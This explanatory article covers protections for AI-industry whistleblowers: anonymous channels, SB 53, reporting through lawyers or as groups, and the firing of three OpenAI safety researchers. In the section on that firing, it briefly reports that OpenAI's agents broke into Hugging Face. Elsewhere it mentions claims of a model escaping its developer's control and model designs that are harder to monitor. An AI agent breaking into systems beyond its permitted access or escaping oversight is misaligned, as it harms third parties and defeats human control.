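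Suppose a company narrows the possible senders of a report to nine employees and lays off four of them in a reorganisation six months later. If the reporter is among the four, they would have to reveal that they sent the report before they could sue over the layoff. They would also need evidence that the company had a list of suspects. A court could order the company to hand over records of its search, but the reporter would have to file the case first, without knowing whether any exist.

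Employers can usually find another reason for a dismissal, and sometimes that reason is true. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees notice.

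### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026 also led to a dispute about motive. The three had worked openly with people outside the company, and the disagreement is about whether they broke its rules. No anonymous channel or traffic analysis is known to have been involved.

OpenAI accused the three of breaking "clear policies" on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the statement that Chan reported, OpenAI added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

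Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It saw that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, deleted messages automatically, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

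In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the letter, internal policies were still developing during that investigation. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and understood that senior colleagues supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive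 within minutes.

Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) add in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni recalls being told he had lost OpenAI's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is right, the contact itself mattered to OpenAI, whatever the three had shared. Koch founded AIWI, and the article is openly critical of OpenAI.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share something the company considers sensitive while believing the job allows it, especially if the rules are changing. Twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the policies and the messages.

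Even if the three had been warning outsiders about a serious danger, SB 53 might not have protected them. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR or Redwood Research. Grassley's bill has a similar limit. A safety researcher who talks to an outside evaluator every day may still have to take a concern to a regulator to get legal protection.

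### Reporting through a lawyer

A reporter can give their name to a lawyer and keep it from everyone else. The lawyer checks whether the law covers the concern, removes details that only a few people would know, and submits the report. If the regulator has questions, it can ask the lawyer.

Having a lawyer use the channel also avoids much of the danger of repeated visits. The reporter never connects to it, so an observer with the channel's logs would see only the lawyer's connections. Someone watching the reporter could still notice calls or messages to the law firm, but people contact lawyers for many reasons. The content of the report can still identify the reporter.

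According to LawAI, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has, since 2016, protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee can therefore show a lawyer a secret test result before deciding whether to report it, but could face a lawsuit for giving it to a journalist.

However, the immunity requires a suspected violation. If the test revealed a danger that no law covers, the immunity would be much less certain to protect an employee who handed over the result, even to a lawyer. SB 53 reduces this problem by making some failures to disclose dangers illegal, but only for the dangers and companies it covers.

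A confidential report made directly to a regulator keeps the person's name less separate from the allegation, because officials hold both. But it creates a dated official record showing that the person reported before any dismissal. A lawyer can keep similar evidence without giving the regulator the person's name.

### Reporting as a group

Jones reports that tech companies increasingly divide up information so that few employees can see a whole problem. One worker might know that a safety test failed, and another that the company released the model anyway. Psst's matching service can connect them with each other and with lawyers who work for free or take a share of any award.

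How well a group hides each member depends on what the report contains. An employer may find no single person who knew everything in it, but can still trace each fact separately. If the report quotes a draft that only nine people opened, whoever supplied it is one of those nine, however many others joined the group. The lawyers can protect that person by leaving the draft out, or by relying on facts that several members could have supplied.

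A larger group also has more people who could expose it. If each of five members has a 5% chance of exposing the group, for example through a careless message, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Psst can reduce this risk by telling members as little as possible about one another.

Matching can't help someone whose colleagues don't know about the problem or won't come forward. It works better for a pattern of misleading safety claims, which many employees may notice over a year, than for a single alarming result that two people saw yesterday.

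### How useful anonymous reports are

Named reports are also easier to investigate, because a recipient can't check an anonymous person's job or easily arrange an interview. Yearly hotline figures from NAVEX, the vendor behind Anthropic's line, have shown that its customers confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. Anonymity may not be the only cause, because people with weak evidence may also be less willing to give their names.

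The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts anonymous tips through lawyers and asks for the person's identity only before paying an award. This shows that an agency can start work on a tip without knowing who sent it. The SEC pays only if the tip leads to a successful enforcement action. According to Bullock and Arnold, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers from 2012, when its programme began, to mid-2025.

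The totals do not separate anonymous tips from named ones, so they aren't evidence that the two are equally valuable. The SEC's anonymous tipsters also have a lawyer who can answer questions and help prepare the evidence. Someone who types a few paragraphs into a web form has no such help, although a secure inbox at least lets investigators ask for more information.

A regulator can check many claims about AI without knowing who made them. If a report gives the date of a safety test and the name of the file with the results, an agency with the power to demand documents can ask for that whole series of tests. It can also compare the report with what the company has told the government. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. If a whistleblower describes an incident that the company never reported, investigators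 can ask the company about that incident.

Officials must also understand what a whistleblower tells them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that they must be able to test a claim that a model has escaped its developer's control. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert. An office without one would struggle to assess even a signed report, and might rely on the whistleblower's job title instead of the evidence.

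### When legal protection is not enough

Combining law and anonymity works best when each can protect the reporter where the other fails. If a channel leaves a 20% chance that the employer will identify the reporter, and the law deters retaliation in 60% of those cases, the chance of retaliation is 20% × 40%, or 8%. It would be 20% with the channel alone, and 40% with the law alone if the employer were certain to identify the reporter.

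These figures are invented, but real reporters often have only one of the two protections, anonymity or the law. Someone who reports a failed test that only two people knew about has almost no anonymity, so they depend on the law. A contractor in California depends on the channel to keep them anonymous because they have almost no statutory protection.

Some employees who use an anonymous channel as the law intends may have no legal protection if it fails to hide their identity. LawAI found that SB 53 opens the internal anonymous process to covered employees who report in good faith, but bans retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who honestly reports a worrying result without enough evidence to meet the higher standard would have no claim under that section if the company identified and fired them. Early warnings often rest on such limited evidence, and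 the people who send them need anonymity most.

Legal remedies are also slow, and compensation can't repair every loss. An engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change status, while a retaliation case can take years. A temporary court order might save the job, but only if the engineer can get one in time.
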